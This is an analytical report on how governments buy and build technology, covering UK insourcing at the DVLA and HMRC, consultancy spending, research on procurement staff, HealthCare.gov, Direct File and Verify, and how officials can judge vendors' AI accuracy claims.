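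The DVLA was the only body in the Institute for Government's review whose figures the institute could examine itself. It found that staff costs rose by about £11.8 million over the two years, but that the agency saved more than £60 million, largely by spending less on IT contractors. This is the best independent evidence that insourcing can save money, and in its summary the institute attributes the £60 million to bringing IT back in-house.

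That is hard to accept in full, because DVLA ran its IT in-house for only about the last six months of the two years, so much of the saving must have come earlier or from something else. The agency may have saved money by preparing to leave, for instance by winding down work under the old contract. It was also moving customers online. The share of transactions that were digital or automated rose from 75% in March 2014 to 92% in March 2016, and DVLA stopped issuing the paper part of the driving licence, which had used more than eight million sheets a year. Both changes would have cut costs whoever ran the IT, although DVLA might have made them later if it had needed to negotiate every change with a supplier.

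Later figures are more relevant but come only from DVLA. *Making our IT work* (2018), a DVLA blog post that also advertised jobs, reports that the agency's IT running costs had fallen by nearly 40%, or around £55 million. That implies earlier costs of about £140 million, which is close enough to the annual cost of the old contract to make the figure plausible. If £55 million is an annual saving, it is more than twice DVLA's forecast, and the agency did not explain the difference. Severe IT incidents fell by 64% in a year, though incidents of all kinds fell by only 8%.

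Some of the gain may have come from avoiding suppliers' prices for new work. *Making a success of digital government* cites a DVLA official who said that a supplier had quoted £26 million for two services, and that the agency then built both, and two more, for less than £5 million. The in-house figure may leave out some overheads, such as management and office costs, and officials are more likely to mention their best example than a typical one. But the missing overheads would have to be more than £21 million to close the gap.

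The agency seems to have escaped dependence on suppliers in the sense that matters most for control, because it can run and change its systems with its own staff. It also trains many of them. The UK government reported in 2025 that all of the agency's junior software engineers now come through its own programmes. The agency could do this partly because it is a large employer in Swansea, away from the London job market, where departments poach each other's staff.

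Having its own engineers didn't give the DVLA control over its priorities. It had to delay repairs to one of its riskiest old systems because the money was needed to implement an urgent change in the law. Markson (2024), in *DVLA told to find 5% efficiency savings*, reported that an independent review had asked the agency to cut spending by 5% over three years, although it had kept its workforce at 2019 levels. An in-house team depends on each year's budget, so it is more exposed to such cuts than a supplier with a signed contract.

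### The tax authority

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also tried to reduce its dependence on a supplier, on a much larger scale, but achieved less than it wanted. Its Aspire contract with the IT company Capgemini, the government's largest IT contract, began in 2004 and cost around £10 billion over 13 years. It took about 84% of HMRC's technology spending between 2006 and 2014. The National Audit Office described the resulting systems as stable but expensive, and found that the contract had contributed to HMRC's technology becoming out of date. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in January 2015 that HMRC had not managed the costs well.

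HMRC had known for some time that it didn't understand its own systems well enough to buy replacements. Capgemini managed the two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, and HMRC wanted to manage them directly so that it could learn what they did. The two sides reached an outline agreement in January 2012, and HMRC then took three years to complete it.

In November 2014 HMRC planned to bring in up to 3,100 of its suppliers' staff by 2017, more than twice the 1,400 people in its IT group. In February 2015, with the terms nearly settled, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would extend a contract with its main supplier. Capgemini, one of HMRC's suppliers, argued that the government had changed its position on extensions. Capgemini would let HMRC take over some services early only if HMRC extended the contract for others.

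Ministers then approved the transfer of the first 228 people in July 2015 but told HMRC to come back with different options for the rest. By November, HMRC had also promised the Treasury savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its computers running without interruption. It settled on a more cautious plan:

| | May 2015 plan | November 2015 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moving in-house | 3,100 | undecided, but far fewer |
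| Services left with existing suppliers for longer | 3, for one to three years | 6, for three years |
| Cost of the programme | £557m | £654m–694m |
| Net present value | £492m, later revised to £565m | £233m–374m |

Net present value is the forecast savings minus the costs, with money in later years counting for less. By HMRC's estimates, the cautious plan was worth £190 million to £330 million less, mostly because HMRC would keep paying suppliers' profit margins and overheads. Some of that money reduced the risk of disrupting tax collection, which brings in more than £500 billion a year, and HMRC thought this was worth paying for. But some of it was the cost of lock-in, because HMRC was in a weak position when Capgemini ran the systems and another department had just undermined the government's policy.

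HMRC forecast that even the smaller plan would save about £200 million a year by 2020-21, roughly a quarter of the cost of the same services. About three quarters of the savings would come from cutting suppliers' margins and overheads, and the rest from organising the work better. HMRC also expected the programme to cost up to £700 million, which would take up to three and a half years of full savings to recover. The National Audit Office deliberately did not evaluate these forecasts.

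HMRC also had to compete for the Capgemini staff it was bringing in-house. Their knowledge of the old systems made them hard to replace and attractive to other employers. On average they earned more than HMRC's own IT staff, although HMRC judged that the two groups' total packages were broadly similar once pensions and other benefits were counted. HMRC set up a government-owned company to employ them because it feared that paying them well as civil servants would set a precedent for other departments. At the time, it estimated that its IT workforce lacked about a quarter of the skills it needed.

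HMRC kept several of the same suppliers after Aspire ended. In 2019 it extended Capgemini's role for two years. Computer Weekly's *HMRC extends contract with Capgemini but embeds flexibility* reported that the company would also help HMRC build up its own IT staff. In 2022 HMRC awarded Capgemini another contract, worth £214.5 million before tax over three to five years, to keep maintaining a set of old but critical applications. HMRC modified that contract in 2025. Computer Weekly also reported that Amazon's cloud business took over three data centres from Fujitsu.

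The 2022 contract costs £43 million to £72 million a year, a small fraction of what Aspire cost, although HMRC has other contracts too. HMRC now depends much less on any single company, but it still struggles to leave the suppliers of its oldest systems, where knowledge is scarcest. In 2025 the UK government said that HMRC relied heavily on outside firms to maintain outdated technology, and that this often cost three to four times as much as maintaining a modern equivalent. HMRC would probably need to replace those systems to end the dependence, and hiring more people to maintain them would do less.

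### When taking work back costs more

HMRC and DVLA are not the only public bodies to have taken back IT work. The Institute for Government lists others that did so between 2014 and 2020, including the Ministry of Justice and the Legal Aid Agency. The banks Lloyds and TSB brought large parts of their IT in-house at about the same time, so the trend may have as much to do with changes in technology as with anything specific to government.

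The institute found no rigorous study of these cases that compared the cost and quality of a service before and after insourcing, and none that checked whether the forecast savings were achieved. It considers the claims of better quality and more flexibility broadly credible, but doubts that insourcing guarantees large long-term savings. Some interviewees thought that many estimates ignored the rising cost of pensions and insurance.

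It found that some councils expected to pay more when they brought services other than IT in-house. One calculated that replacing a failing waste collection contractor with its own employees would cost an extra £800,000 a year. About £500,000 of that was pension contributions, and the rest was overtime, because council staff worked 36 hours a week and the contractor's staff had worked 40. The council instead set up its own company, which did not have to offer the full council pension. Other councils made the reasonable choice to accept higher costs because they wanted better quality or more control.

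Savings elsewhere could be small. Islington, a London borough that provides services in-house by default, put its net savings at £14 million, or 3.5%, from taking back £400 million of services since 2010. If a contractor made its money on a labour-intensive service by paying people less, the council may save little once it pays them properly. Software can save money in other ways. DVLA avoided paying a supplier's price for each change, and it could reuse what it had built.

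The institute's most debatable advice is that public bodies that are bad at managing contracts should consider doing the work themselves, because learning to run a service is probably easier and cheaper than learning to negotiate with large outsourcing companies. One council discovered only after taking a service back that it had been failing because the council was a weak client. But a body that didn't monitor its contractor may not monitor its own staff either. The institute also recommends at least two years of planning and the early recruitment of experienced managers, both of which a weak public body will find difficult.

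Insourcing decisions also get less scrutiny in one respect, because a public body can bring work in-house without inviting competing bids. When it outsources a large service, it normally has to invite bids, which gives it at least some prices to compare. Without them, a fair comparison depends on officials' honesty, and some officials warned the institute that colleagues could rig the assessment to get the answer they wanted.

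### Consultants

Consultants ought to be the easiest suppliers to give up, since in theory they only advise and then leave. They also show how badly governments measure their dependence. In the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025), auditors compared four sources for what the UK's central government spent on consultants:

| Source | 2017-18 | 2021-22 | 2022-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | £0.94bn | £1.50bn | £1.34bn |
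| Departments' returns to the Treasury | £1.33bn | £1.57bn | £1.36bn |
| Oxygen Finance, a commercial database of invoices | £1.49bn | £2.26bn | £1.68bn |
| Jaggaer, software that tracks departments' purchases | £1.40bn | £2.61bn | £2.23bn |

The highest of the four spending figures for 2022-23 is two thirds higher than the lowest. Over the five years, spending rose by 2% according to the returns to the Treasury and by 59% according to Jaggaer. All four sources show spending falling in the last year. The digital workforce was growing that year, but emergency work on Brexit and the pandemic was also ending.

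The sources disagree mainly because departments use different definitions. The Cabinet Office defines consultancy as time-limited advice from outside the organisation, but a department may now hire one company to design, manage and deliver an entire digital programme, with advice, temporary staff and a finished service all under the same contract. The Home Office's largest "consultancy" contract was a £51 million mobile communications programme that included work most people wouldn't call consultancy.

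Cutting consultancy spending may not reduce a department's dependence on outside technology suppliers. In two commercial databases, technology or technical advice makes up only 16% or 17% of central government's consultancy spending, which is less than £400 million even on the highest estimate of the total. The UK government's review attributed 19% of the public sector's £26 billion technology bill, nearly £5 billion, to consultants, and central government's proportional share of that would be about £2 billion. Rounding or a one-year difference between the figures can't explain a gap this wide. Most of the people the review counted as IT consultants are probably building and running systems, so a department could cut its official consultancy spending sharply without reducing their work.

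Successive governments have still tried to reduce the official figure for consultancy spending. From 2010 the Cabinet Office had to approve consultancy contracts of £20,000 or more, but it withdrew these controls in 2023 to save departments paperwork. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to stop non-essential consultancy spending and to halve the total in later years. Ministers must now approve consultancy contracts worth £600,000 or more, or lasting at least nine months. The government expects to save more than £700 million a year by 2028-29. The National Audit Office found no reliable figure for total consultancy spending, so it will be difficult to tell whether the government has succeeded.

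The government had already set up its own alternative, the Government Consulting Hub, in May 2021. Its 70 to 100 staff did strategy work for departments and advised them on when they could avoid hiring consultants. The Cabinet Office closed the hub in January 2023 to help reduce the number of civil servants. The hub recovered its costs by charging departments, so closing it did not obviously save money, and departments had one less alternative to private firms. Australia, France and Germany still have similar bodies. Germany's, a state-owned company, has more than 900 staff.

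Australia went furthest in linking recruitment to outsourcing. In 2023 its public service adopted a framework that lists core work which only public servants may do. Between 2023 and 2024 it gained 18,747 permanent employees and had 2,285 fewer temporary staff, or about eight permanent employees gained for each temporary one lost. The figures cover all occupations, not only technologists. They leave out the employees of consultancies and outsourcing firms, so the new staff may have replaced more outside work than the fall in temporary staff shows. Some of the new staff will have been doing work that nobody did before.

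## Do governments with skilled technical staff get better results?

Hiring technologists could get a government better systems for its money even if it spends as much on suppliers as before. Nobody has tested this properly for software, but economists have studied a similar question, which is how much the results of other government purchases, such as medicines and road repairs, depend on the people who do the buying. They have mostly found that the buyers matter a great deal.

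### Federal offices that lost a colleague

Comparing offices that have good staff with offices that have poor staff is misleading, because the most competent agencies take on the hardest work and hard contracts go wrong more often. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) showed this using 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015. It measured each bureau's competence with a government-wide survey in which employees rate the quality of their own unit's work. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission scored highest, and the Department of Justice and the Department of Veterans Affairs scored lowest, yet contracts at Justice and Veterans Affairs kept closer to budget and schedule.

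One study used deaths in service to measure how a bureau's competence affects its contracts. The death of a relatively young, well-paid manager or office worker tended to lower a bureau's competence without changing what it bought, and the timing was unrelated to how difficult its contracts were. By this method, raising a bureau's competence by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between bureaus, cut delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and halved the number of renegotiations. The average contract in the sample cost $892,000 instead of the agreed $532,000 and took 486 days instead of 244. If every bureau had matched one in the top tenth, the government would have saved about $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

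The estimate is about ten times as large as the one from a simple comparison, possibly because difficult contracts hid the benefit of good staff in that comparison. The method may also overstate the benefit. A contract may fall behind because the person running it has died, however good the office is, and the method would count that delay as an effect of competence, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

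The survey also asked about skills, incentives and cooperation within each unit. The researchers couldn't use the deaths to separate the effects of these three, but their other evidence pointed to cooperation as the main reason some bureaus did better. Buying a complex service takes lawyers, engineers and contract managers who work together until the job is finished. If Decarolis and colleagues are right, an agency that hires a brilliant engineer but leaves them out of contract discussions will gain little.

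Much of this probably carries over to software, because the contracts covered 821 kinds of service and construction work and many of them changed after signing, as software contracts do. But the estimates are averages across all of that work, and they measure the competence of whole bureaus, not of their technical staff specifically.

### Russian officials buying ordinary goods

Price measures performance better when everyone is buying the same thing. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016, using the text of the contracts to sort them into narrow groups of near-identical goods. Procurement officers in Russia often change jobs or buy for several organisations, so the researchers could compare the prices that the same hospital or school paid when working with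 different officers.

Prices fell sharply when an organisation switched to a more effective officer and rose when it switched to a less effective one. Differences between buyers accounted for 39% of the variation in prices for the same item, with about half due to the individual officer and half to the organisation. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the standard of the 75th percentile would save around 12%, or $10 billion a year. The buyers who paid less set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders, and they also tended to have fewer delays and overruns.

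The exact share depends on the method, since Decarolis and colleagues quote 60% from a 2017 version of the same research. Even 39% is a large share for a job that looks routine.

The study applies well to laptops and software licences, where the buyer mostly needs to get a fair price for a standard product. It fits the British case in which twelve departments bought Google products through seven resellers and missed a discount. But saving money there takes knowledge of the market, which a department may not gain by hiring programmers. The study offers little guidance on buying a new benefits system, because no two departments buy the same one and a low price may only mean that the supplier has left something out.

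Best and colleagues also found that the same rule can help some buyers and hurt others. For some goods, Russia pays a winning bidder who offers foreign-made products only 85% of its bid. The rule cut prices by 12% for the least effective quarter of buyers, because it drew in local bidders who had previously stayed away. It cut prices by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter, and prices rose for some of the best buyers. A central rule for technology purchases, such as a ban on contract extensions, might likewise help a weak department and hinder a strong one.

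### Highway engineers and consultants

Research on American roads bears most closely on the reformers' argument, because it compares governments that use their own engineers with governments that rely on consultants. State transport departments plan a project, publish detailed plans, hire the lowest bidder to build it and supervise the work. They can do the planning themselves or pay a consultant.

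Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed transport officials and road builders across the US states about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of two-lane road, and compared the answers with what states paid for resurfacing. Costs were almost 20% higher, or $70,000 more per lane-mile, for each standard deviation increase in respondents' concern about the cost of consultants. They were 16% lower for each standard deviation increase in transport employees per resident.

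Survey respondents described how this might happen. A consultant, or an overworked engineer, draws up a plan that lacks detail. Builders can't tell exactly what the job will involve, so they bid high to cover the risk. Then the plan turns out to be wrong, and the state has to negotiate a change with a builder who already has the contract. Each additional change that respondents expected on a project was associated with about $25,000 in added cost per lane-mile.

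Liscow and colleagues accept that these are correlations. A state with crowded cities and difficult ground might have expensive roads and also need more consultants. People in a state where everything is expensive might also be more willing to blame consultants, and both groups in the survey have their own reasons to blame them. Most of the procurement practices in the survey had no relationship with cost, and when researchers check many practices across only 50 states, a few will correlate with cost by chance.

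Their later work on California is more convincing. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) compares individual engineers across more than 1,700 state highway projects. Each project has a project head, who manages it from planning to completion, and a construction head, who deals with the builder on site. The researchers measured an engineer's quality by how much more the engineer earned than their job title and the year would predict, because California's engineers earn raises through experience and performance.

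Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th cut the cost per mile by 14%, or $384,000 on the median project. A good construction head reduced overruns but affected the total cost only when the project head was good too. The plans and the contract apparently determine most of a road's cost before work starts.

The finding about project heads probably matters more for software than any other result in this literature. It suggests that an agency gains most from its technical staff before it signs a contract, and that a team hired to oversee a badly specified contract can only limit the damage. However, engineers in the study were not assigned to projects at random. If the better engineers got the easier roads, they would look more effective than they are. The researchers argue that California does the reverse, in which case the true effect is larger than estimated.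 Differences between individual engineers explained only about 7% of the variation in costs.

When the share of a district's engineers who retired in a year rose by one percentage point, the average cost of that year's projects rose by 4.3% and the average project took about 12 days longer. The median cost rose by about half as much, and that rise could have been due to chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the increase in average cost.

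Liscow and colleagues estimate that a highway project head one standard deviation better than average saves the state about $749,000 a year, or $475,000 if each engineer completes only one project every three years. The average project head costs $154,000 in salary and benefits, and senior engineers in private firms earn $210,000 to $380,000. On these figures, the state could match private pay and still save a lot of money. The UK pays its technical architects about £30,000 a year less than private employers do. This is a poor way to save money if a good technical architect saves the government even a fraction as much as a good highway engineer.

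Software and research are both harder to specify in advance than roads. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, studied contracts awarded by the US Air Force's research laboratory. They used unexpected shifts in retirements among contract officers to estimate how the remaining officers' workload affected results. With the same budget and number of purchases, one additional officer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. Patents are a rough measure of success, and plenty of useful software never produces one. But the result suggests that the buyer's time and attention affect the outcome even when nobody can specify it in advance.

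All of this research is about informed buyers, governments whose staff plan, negotiate and supervise while outside companies do the work. None of it shows whether a government that writes its own software does better than one that buys it.

### Seven countries and their IT industries

The main international comparison of government technology is about twenty years old. *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004), a conference paper, covered the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. According to Prospect's *Public sector IT failures*, the study scored government projects from 1990 to 2003, and the share eventually scrapped varied sharply between countries. Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues give the full account in their book *Digital Era Governance* (2008).

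A study of seven countries found that government IT performed worse where the IT industry had more power over the government. The researchers rated the industry's power by the pattern of contracts, the dominance of the largest firms, and how much IT expertise the government had kept. They rated the performance of government IT by how often projects failed catastrophically, whether prices were competitive, and how modern the government's systems were compared with those of private companies in the same country. Seven cases are too few for ordinary statistics, so they used a "fuzzy-set" method, scoring how far each country belonged to categories such as "powerful IT industry" and then comparing the scores.

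According to one review in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance*, the Netherlands did best and the UK worst. A handful of firms dominated the British market, and the reviewer says public management reforms had seriously undermined the government's own capacity.

The comparison supports the reformers only in part. In-house expertise is one of three components in the measure of industry power, and Britain had both weak expertise and a concentrated market, so it is unclear which did the harm. Dunleavy and colleagues recommend both keeping expertise and maintaining competition. Government Technology's *Digital Era Governance* reported that the US, like Canada and Japan, had kept fairly strong in-house capacity. Yet the FBI abandoned a $170 million case-file system after five years of work, and Prospect thought that the US tax authority's $30 billion modernisation in the mid-1990s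 probably held the record for a civil IT overrun.

Some governments also had ways of disciplining suppliers that didn't depend on technologists. A newspaper column among the LSE reviews retells the book's story of how Fujitsu's board flew to London in alarm after its British subsidiary abandoned a public contract. In Japan, a company that did this could expect no more government work, whereas in Britain the damage to its reputation would soon have passed.

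The same researchers chose the criteria and did the scoring, and they left out health, social care and defence, where governments run some of their largest systems. Poor results could also make the industry powerful, rather than the reverse, because a government whose own projects keep failing has good reason to hand them to a big company.

### Fifteen people for nineteen suppliers

The most recent British evidence comes from auditors. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) reviewed the watchdog's earlier reports on digital programmes and added interviews with officials and suppliers. It found that the way departments dealt with suppliers had helped to push five large programmes into difficulty:

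| Programme | Original cost | Latest reported cost | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services mobile network | £9,419m | £11,207m | 19% | 7 years |
| Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit | £2,016m | £2,928m | 45% | 6 years |
| National police database | £671m | £1,128m | 68% | 5 years |
| Digital services at the border | £199m | £311m | 56% | 3 years |
| Electronic tagging of offenders | £130m | £153m | 18% | 8 years |

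Together the five cost about £3.3 billion more than planned, an increase of 26%. That figure is rough. The original estimate for Universal Credit is in 2017-18 prices and the latest is in 2022-23 prices, so some of the increase is inflation. The emergency network accounts for more than half of the total, and its "original" cost is a 2019 estimate that leaves out earlier increases. The auditors had already reported problems in all five programmes, and they don't compare them with similar programmes that had better staff. They also say that commercial decisions were one of several factors.

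The government had about 6,000 people working on procurement of all kinds, and 15 of them managed its relationships with its 19 largest digital suppliers. The central digital office had the technical expertise, but it had four people working on procurement and no formal responsibility for it. More than 28,000 people worked in digital and data jobs across government.

The British government had plenty of technologists but often left them out of purchasing decisions. Several chief digital officers told the National Audit Office that departments had excluded them from advising on purchases, or had brought them in only after approving the business case or signing the contract. When specialists asked for features that a system would need to be secure or maintainable, commercial teams sometimes removed them and counted the removal as a saving. Commercial teams also discouraged digital staff from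 talking to suppliers before a competition because they thought it legally risky, though the auditors thought that in many cases it wasn't.

These accounts come mostly from digital leaders, who would naturally like more say over contracts. But they match what economists found about American federal offices, where cooperation seemed to matter most, and about California, where the early stages did. The auditors also point out that the buyer usually has to do more at the start of a digital programme than of a construction project. A builder can design a hospital after winning the contract, but a department that wants a new computer system has to work out beforehand how it will connect to the old ones, and only the department knows what those are.

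Digital programmes may be riskier in any case. In 2022-23, officials and government reviewers gave the worst rating, meaning success looked unachievable, to five of 31 digital programmes (16%) and 23 of 232 major programmes of all types (10%). With so few digital programmes, the gap could easily be chance.

Negotiations with Microsoft may show whether involving technologists helps. In 2024 the government's buying agency and Microsoft failed to agree terms before their discount agreement expired. The government briefly extended the agreement and brought the central digital office into the negotiations, hoping to get more than a lower price. The auditors thought this could become a model if it worked.

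### HealthCare.gov

Reformers often cite the rescue of HealthCare.gov, which broke down in October 2013. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2014 that the health agency in charge had begun without settled requirements and had supervised its contractors poorly. The agency's commitments on the main system had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million. The agency had also kept the job of integrating the contractors' work. The health department's inspector general later concluded that the project had lacked clear leadership.

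That autumn a small group of engineers, mostly from technology companies, joined the agency's staff and contractors. They set up monitoring that showed which parts of the site were failing and met daily to decide what to fix next. The government reported that the site's error rate fell from about 6% to under 1% by the start of December. About 5.4 million people chose a plan through the federal site in its first enrolment season.

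This compares the same site, with much the same code, a few weeks apart, so something done in those weeks clearly worked. But several things changed at once. The White House put a senior manager in charge, a contractor took over fitting the parts together, the agency added computing capacity, and the existing contractors' programmers wrote many of the fixes. Few of the rescuers were permanent civil servants, and some later founded companies that sell software work to government. The rescue is good evidence for putting technically capable people in charge, but much weaker evidence for employing them permanently.

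The site's login system allows a more direct comparison of costs. The Atlantic reported in 2015 that the original had cost about $250 million to build and that a small team had built its replacement for about $4 million. The agency had intended the original to serve its other websites as well, and the second team could learn from the first team's mistakes, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

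### Satisfied clients

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the US Digital Service and 18F in 2016. 18F had worked on 32 projects at 18 agencies, mostly building software and managing projects. The Digital Service had worked on 13 projects at 11 agencies, mostly as an adviser. Managers of those projects gave each team an average satisfaction score above four out of five.

The auditors found, however, that neither team had a full set of measurable goals or had properly assessed its results against them. They also wanted the government to spell out how the teams should work with agencies' own chief information officers. Later that year, GSA's inspector general criticized 18F's finances more harshly.

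A satisfaction survey is a weak test of whether these teams improved government technology. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no help, or checked whether the resulting systems cost less or lasted longer. The managers who had asked for help were also the most likely to appreciate it. Still, 18F's clients were paying for its time, and they mostly did not complain that it was wasting their money.

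### Direct File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offered its Direct File tax service in 12 states in 2024 and in 25 in 2025. IRS staff built it with the U.S. Digital Service, 18F and some contractors. They started with taxpayers who had simple returns and added more tax situations later, whereas HealthCare.gov opened to most of the country on one day.

The pilot worked. The agency accepted 140,803 returns in 2024 and 296,531 the following year. Of the pilot users who answered a survey, 90% rated the experience excellent or above average. But most of those respondents had finished their returns, while about two thirds of the roughly 423,000 people who logged in during the pilot never filed through it, many presumably because the service didn't yet cover their circumstances. There was also no comparison of users' error rates or satisfaction with those of similar taxpayers who used commercial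 software.

Direct File was cheaper than commercial tax preparation if one counts only running costs, and much more expensive if one includes development. The IRS put the cost of the pilot at $24.6 million, or about $175 a return, of which $2.4 million, or $17 a return, went on running the service. It estimated that users had saved $5.6 million in preparation fees, or about $40 each. The Treasury later put the cost of the 2025 season at about $41 million, or $138 a return. The average cost was falling as more people used the service, as one would expect for software, and might have fallen a good deal further.

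The government ended the tax service after two seasons, too soon to show whether it would have been better value than the commercial alternative. The Government Accountability Office had warned in 2024 that the agency's early estimates left out some start-up costs, and critics could use the high cost per return against the service. The two seasons do show that a mixed team of civil servants and contractors can build a tax service that people like.

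### Verify

The UK's Government Digital Service had a much stronger reputation than most in-house government technology teams when it created Verify, a single way for people to prove their identity online to any government service. It wrote the standards and ran the central hub. The government paid private companies for each user to do the identity checks.

In 2019 the National Audit Office compared Verify's results with the Government Digital Service's own forecasts. The team had expected 25 million users by 2020 and had 3.6 million by February 2019. It had expected nine in ten applicants to pass the checks, and about half did. Only 19 government services used Verify, and some still needed to check people by hand. The programme had cost at least £154 million, and the team had cut its estimate of the benefits from £873 million to £217 million.

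Verify's missed forecast is a clear failure, but it doesn't show that a vendor would have done better. The companies that struggled to match applicants with their records were vendors, following rules that the in-house team had written. Universal Credit claimants had particular trouble, and only 38% of them could prove their identity online through Verify, perhaps because people on low incomes often have thin credit histories and few of the documents that such checks rely on.

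The team also needed other departments to adopt Verify, but they could decline. HM Revenue & Customs, which had the most online users, kept its own login system. The Government Digital Service had good engineers and a sensible idea, but it could neither make the tax authority join nor change Verify enough to persuade it to.

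## Can officials judge the AI systems they buy?

Suppose a company offers a benefits agency software that scores claims for fraud. In the company's tests, the software flagged 90% of the fraudulent claims and cleared 90% of the honest ones. The agency handles 10,000 claims, and 2% of them are fraudulent. If the software does as well as it did in the tests, these are the results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
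|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 claimants flagged, 980 are honest, so about 84% of the flags are wrong. The company's figures were true, but honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one, so a tenth of the honest claimants is far more people than nine-tenths of the fraudsters.

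The share of flags that are wrong is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp), where d is the detection rate (here 0.9), f is the false alarm rate, or the share of honest claims that the software flags (0.1), and p is the base rate, or the share of all claims that are fraudulent (0.02). The first two rates describe the software, but the base rate depends on the agency's own claimants. If half the claims in the company's tests were fraudulent, only 10% of the flags in those tests would have been wrong.

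The software could still be worth buying. Investigators would find fraud in about one of every six flagged files, compared with one of every 50 files picked at random. But if the agency stopped payments to everybody the software flagged, it would cut off more than five honest people for each fraudster. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2%.

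An official can do this sum with school arithmetic, but has to know that the false alarm rate matters and that the agency must supply the base rate itself. It takes more training to ask how the company decided which claims in its tests were fraudulent, or whether the software flags honest people in one group far more often than in another. If the company counted only the frauds that investigators had caught, its figures don't measure how well the software detects the kinds that investigators miss. Checking the company's figures is harder still. An agency that thoroughly investigated 500 random claims would expect to find about ten frauds, which is too few to tell software that catches 90% of fraud from software that catches 70%. A statistician would know to take a larger sample, or to sample flagged and cleared claims separately.

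### What vendors tell buyers

Most vendors don't volunteer these figures. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments formed in 2023, now has more than 600 member organisations. It publishes a fact sheet of 23 open-ended questions for buyers to ask AI vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed fact sheets on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

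Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Vendors did as badly at reporting performance. In 21 fact sheets the vendor reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

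That claim is less informative than the fraud company's, because a single accuracy figure mixes missed cases with false alarms. Software that cleared every claim in the example would be 98% accurate but would never catch a fraudster. None of the vendors had tested its product on a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products.

The scores measure how much the vendors wrote down, so a product with a poor fact sheet may still work well. The coalition mainly checks that fact sheets are complete and leaves each government to interpret the answers. Vendors must also fill one in to join the coalition, which gives them a reason to submit something but little reason to make it informative.

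Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors worried that competitors would read whatever they disclosed, since the coalition publishes many of the fact sheets and anybody can request others under public-records laws. Small companies without lawyers worried most. Some vendors saw their methods as their main advantage over rivals. Others had built their product on a model from a company such as OpenAI and didn't know what data had gone into it. Many vendors treated the fact sheet as an advertisement, because it might be the first thing a customer read about them. Some customers had little interest in the details. A finance specialist for a small city said they didn't care how the AI was programmed, only whether it solved the problem.

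These reasons explain some omissions better than others. A company might well harm itself by publishing its methods, but it can publish its false alarm rate without revealing how the software works. A company that rents its model may be unable to describe the training data, but it can still test the product it sells.

Vendors sometimes say more in conversation. A city privacy specialist recalled that one vendor gave fuller answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a fact sheet works better as the start of a discussion than as an assessment. Officials who can ask good follow-up questions will therefore learn more from a fact sheet than those who only file it.

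### Who sees the purchase

Experts can ask questions only about purchases that reach them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so their control over it depended on how they bought it.

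In a full procurement, a city publishes its requirements, a committee scores the proposals, and lawyers negotiate a contract. Cities often skipped these steps for AI. If a subscription's price was under a set threshold, an employee could buy it with a city purchasing card without approval. A department could also accept a tool as a gift or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated, usually without changing its terms. Vendors also added AI features to software cities already used.

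Cost thresholds made sense when the price of a purchase was a fair guide to its risk. But a free transcription tool may send confidential conversations to its maker. One IT director worried about this with a tool that an employee had started using.

The cities differed in how many purchases their reviewers saw. In one, the IT leader often learned of small purchases only after departments had made them. Another sent everything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central review. Staff in the first city would therefore have examined fewer AI tools than staff in the second, however skilled they were.

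Where a review did take place, it usually covered security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems. These are sensible checks for ordinary software, which people generally assume does what its programmers intended, but they don't show whether a prediction is likely to be right. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information.

Cities that asked for performance figures had trouble interpreting them. A privacy manager said that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but didn't know what counted as good. R-squared would also have been the wrong measure for a fraud score, because it gives almost no indication of how many honest people the software would flag. Several employees wanted fixed thresholds, but under the available guidance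 each city has to set its own.

Officials' authority mattered as much as their knowledge. When a vendor told one chief data officer that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused the purchase. She could do this because her city had made AI reviews compulsory. In other cities, purchases went ahead even after reviewers found that the vendors didn't meet the city's standards.

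Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal process. This is plausible, but it is based on the impressions of 19 people, not a count of purchases. The researchers also found their cities through personal contacts, and most were medium-sized or large. Employees in the smaller cities felt less prepared, so including more small towns would probably have made the results look worse.

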